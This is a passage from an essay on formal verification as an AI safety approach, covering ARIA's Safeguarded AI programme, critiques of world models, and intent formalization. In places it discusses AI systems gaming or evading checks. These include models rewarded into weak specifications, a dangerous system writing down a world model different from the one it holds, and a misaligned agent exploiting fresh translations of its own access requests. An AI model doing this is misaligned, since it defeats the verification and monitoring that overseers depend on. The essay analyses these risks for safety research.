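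This resembles the reward that led Re:Form's models to write weak specifications. Requiring theorems to be useful should filter out empty statements, but it might miss a theorem with one convenient extra condition if the theorem still helped when the condition held. This error does little harm in a mathematics library. It would matter more if the translator learned to add such conditions there and later wrote safety specifications.

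The paper also gives the example of replacing old software with a verified version. An AI system would infer from the old code what the program was meant to do, and people would help refine the specification. Suppose the old program accepts a password for an hour after it expires. The translator has to decide whether that is a grace period or a security hole. If it chooses the grace period, the new program can come with a proof that it correctly accepts passwords for an hour after they expire.

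### Who would approve the formal statement?

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from "collective deliberation". They think explicit specifications would help democratic oversight, because a regulator or a member of the public could challenge the assumptions. That is an advantage over a system whose developer never writes its assumptions down. But the capture-the-flag experiment showed that people can read a specification and still be unable to judge it, and a world model of a power grid would be far longer than the specifications in that game.

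They also expect AI systems to help by criticizing specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ. Another safeguard is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup controller if the world model appears to be wrong. Monitoring compares the formal statement with the world instead of with another model's reading of it, so it could catch mistakes that several translators share. In the warehouse, a sensor that recorded people moving faster than 1.5 metres per second could trigger the backup before anyone was hurt. Monitoring would not help with a bad specification, though, because the world can match the model while the robot does something the specification should have forbidden.

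### How the British programme changed

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, develop AI systems that could use them, and demonstrate the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. In April 2025, the University of Oxford reported that nine teams would work on the applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

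ARIA then dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million grant for machine learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also gave up a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. It had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but concluded that it had been wrong.

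Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, took over as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper" has become less likely. Under a gatekeeper arrangement, powerful AI would act only through a verified checking system.

The move to software makes faithful specifications easier to write, because engineers can completely describe a program's possible inputs but not everything people in a warehouse might do. AI has also made proofs much easier to produce. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose models, given ready-made specifications, wrote verified code for 82% of Dafny tasks, 44% of Verus tasks and 27% of Lean tasks.

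Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One part of the programme therefore develops tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another part studies how the people affected by a system could decide which risks to accept. Ammann also lists as an open question how far the whole approach depends on the AI systems being aligned and reliable.

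According to the call for proposals, a specification may be incomplete and omit real attacks. Each project therefore works in eight-week cycles, and an independent team spends one week of each cycle trying to break what the project has built. Projects must also publish their specifications and proofs. Attacking the finished system is a good check on translation, because an attacker can exploit a gap that no one noticed in the formulas. By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million.

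Even a faithful specification would leave out many attacks. The call excludes phishing, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. By its estimate, the attacks it covers cause 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime.

### Does the hard part just move?

Dickson made a broader version of this criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols and that most of the difficulty lies in representing the world in symbols. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the Perseverance rover's landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

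Dickson thinks biology is even harder. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would need a model of what it does in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Dickson also points out that a proof about a DNA-making machine is useless to a buyer who can't tell whether the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes.

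One reader objected that Dickson's essay attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make, which is for machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Their paper does suggest this, but it also describes a system that would keep any sequence's risk of harmful uses below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against this second proposal but weak against the first. The second also relies more on the translator, which would have to decide nearly everything about what "harmful" means but would have little to decide if given a list of forbidden sequences.

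Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in the comments on the essay that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable and don't have to verify existing ones. An untrusted AI could then submit a design with a proof that the design meets specified goals, and a small trusted program could check the proof.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could write down all the goals that matter. A programmer can specify that two motors must never run in opposite directions, but it is much harder to specify that a program won't set off an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Omohundro answered a similar challenge by narrowing the aim to protecting infrastructure, for example by proving that hardware doesn't leak secret keys. That aim is more realistic, but checking an untrusted AI's proof protects people only if someone other than that AI wrote the goals.

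Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. They argue that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, an accurate world model must be possible. But the dangerous system might have an accurate model and write down a different one, as in the vault example.

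Dickson also expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models and specifications. Lean's community has since certified an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but AI has also improved at writing specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed the tests for most programming-contest problems, so for small programs the gap between AI's help with proofs and with specifications is narrower than the essay suggests. We can't infer from this result how well AI would model a virus or a crowd.

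Some advocates want to make proof a legal requirement. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds. Such a law would give developers a reason to prefer weak specifications, which are easier to satisfy, so lawmakers would also have to decide who writes them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a critic welcomes verified software but argues that it can't replace other work on AI safety.

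### Only the user knows what the user meant

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts from the more ordinary problem that people now accept AI-written code they never read. For example, a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. A verifier could certify either program, depending on the specification. Lahiri argues that only the user can say which specification is right, because the intention exists nowhere else.

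Lahiri distinguishes this from autoformalization, which starts with a complete text. A short request leaves out most of what a specification needs, so the translator has to fill in the rest or ask. How much to formalize depends on how reliable the program has to be:

| Form of specification | For "remove duplicates" | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 must give 1, 3, 4 | That one list |
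| Code contract | The program checks each result as it runs | Every list the program actually receives |
| Logical contract | A verifier proves that the result is always right | Every possible list |
| Specialised language | A tool generates the program from a full description | The whole program |

A user can easily judge a test, and a system called TiCoder uses tests to check code without requiring the user to read a formula. It has a model write several programs, looks for an input on which they give different results, and asks the user which result is right. In a study that Lahiri reports, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, though the tasks were small benchmark problems.

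Logical contracts are harder to judge. Experts had labelled one GPT-4 specification as strong, but it required only that every item in the result appear in both of two lists and that no item appear twice. An empty result always satisfies those conditions. An automated test similar to SpecRL's reward for rejecting wrong outputs found the fault, but it needed examples of correct outputs, which have to come from someone who knows what the program is for.

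When a tool generates a program from a specialised language, a mistranslation into that language ends up in the program. In a system called 3DGen, language models translate the documents that define network formats, and a tool then generates programs that provably read those formats as the translation describes them. 3DGen has handled 20 standard formats, including DNS, which computers use to look up website addresses. Programmers can test the result on ordinary network traffic, so relying on a translator is safer here than for a contract that nobody has yet disputed.

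Lahiri considers one user who wants one program, but a power grid has millions of users who may want different things. Similarly, a bank's approval of its lending rules shows only that the rules match the bank's intentions, not that borrowers would think them fair. Ammann leaves the question of whose intentions should count to the part of ARIA's programme on public decisions about risk.

### Three ways to use a formal statement

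How exposed a system is to a bad translation depends mainly on how often someone translates and whether anyone reads the result. Here are three cases, two of them in real use:

| | Fixed specification | Reusable rule set | Fresh translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | seL4, a small operating-system core | AWS's policy checker | An AI agent that translates its own access requests |
| Who writes the formal statement | Verification engineers | A model drafts the rules and the customer's experts correct them | The agent |
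| How often it changes | Rarely | When the policy changes | With every request |
| What an unfaithful one could cost | A security hole in every device that uses it | The same wrong answer for everyone the rule affects | Access to data the agent shouldn't see, one request at a time |

Verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The US defence research agency DARPA later used seL4 in a project on secure vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. According to Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, expert attackers could not break the project's verified flight software. A mistake in a specification like this could do great harm, because it would affect every copy of the software. But outsiders have years to find it, and no model can adjust the specification to suit a particular case.

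A reusable rule set spreads mistakes in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues expect their approach to become cheaper over time because developers could check each new AI system against existing specifications. A condition missing from those specifications would then be missing for every later system, while the specifications gained a reputation for having been checked many times. The advantage of reuse is that people have time to read the rules. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each formal statement, a policy with 200 rules takes about 33 hours to read and only needs to be read once. If a model writes a new statement for each of 5,000 requests a week, reading them all takes 833 hours a week, or about 21 full-time reviewers.

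Nobody will read most fresh translations. Each one can do less damage than a bad rule, but the translator can treat similar cases differently, as in the loan example. A misaligned model would have the most freedom in these translations.

In practice, many systems combine these uses. AWS's customers approve the rules once, but models still translate every question into the policy's terms. A company with an AI agent could reduce its risk further by having people write the access rules and taking the agent's identity and permissions from the company's own database. The agent would then translate only its reason for wanting the data, and a person could read that part whenever the records were sensitive.
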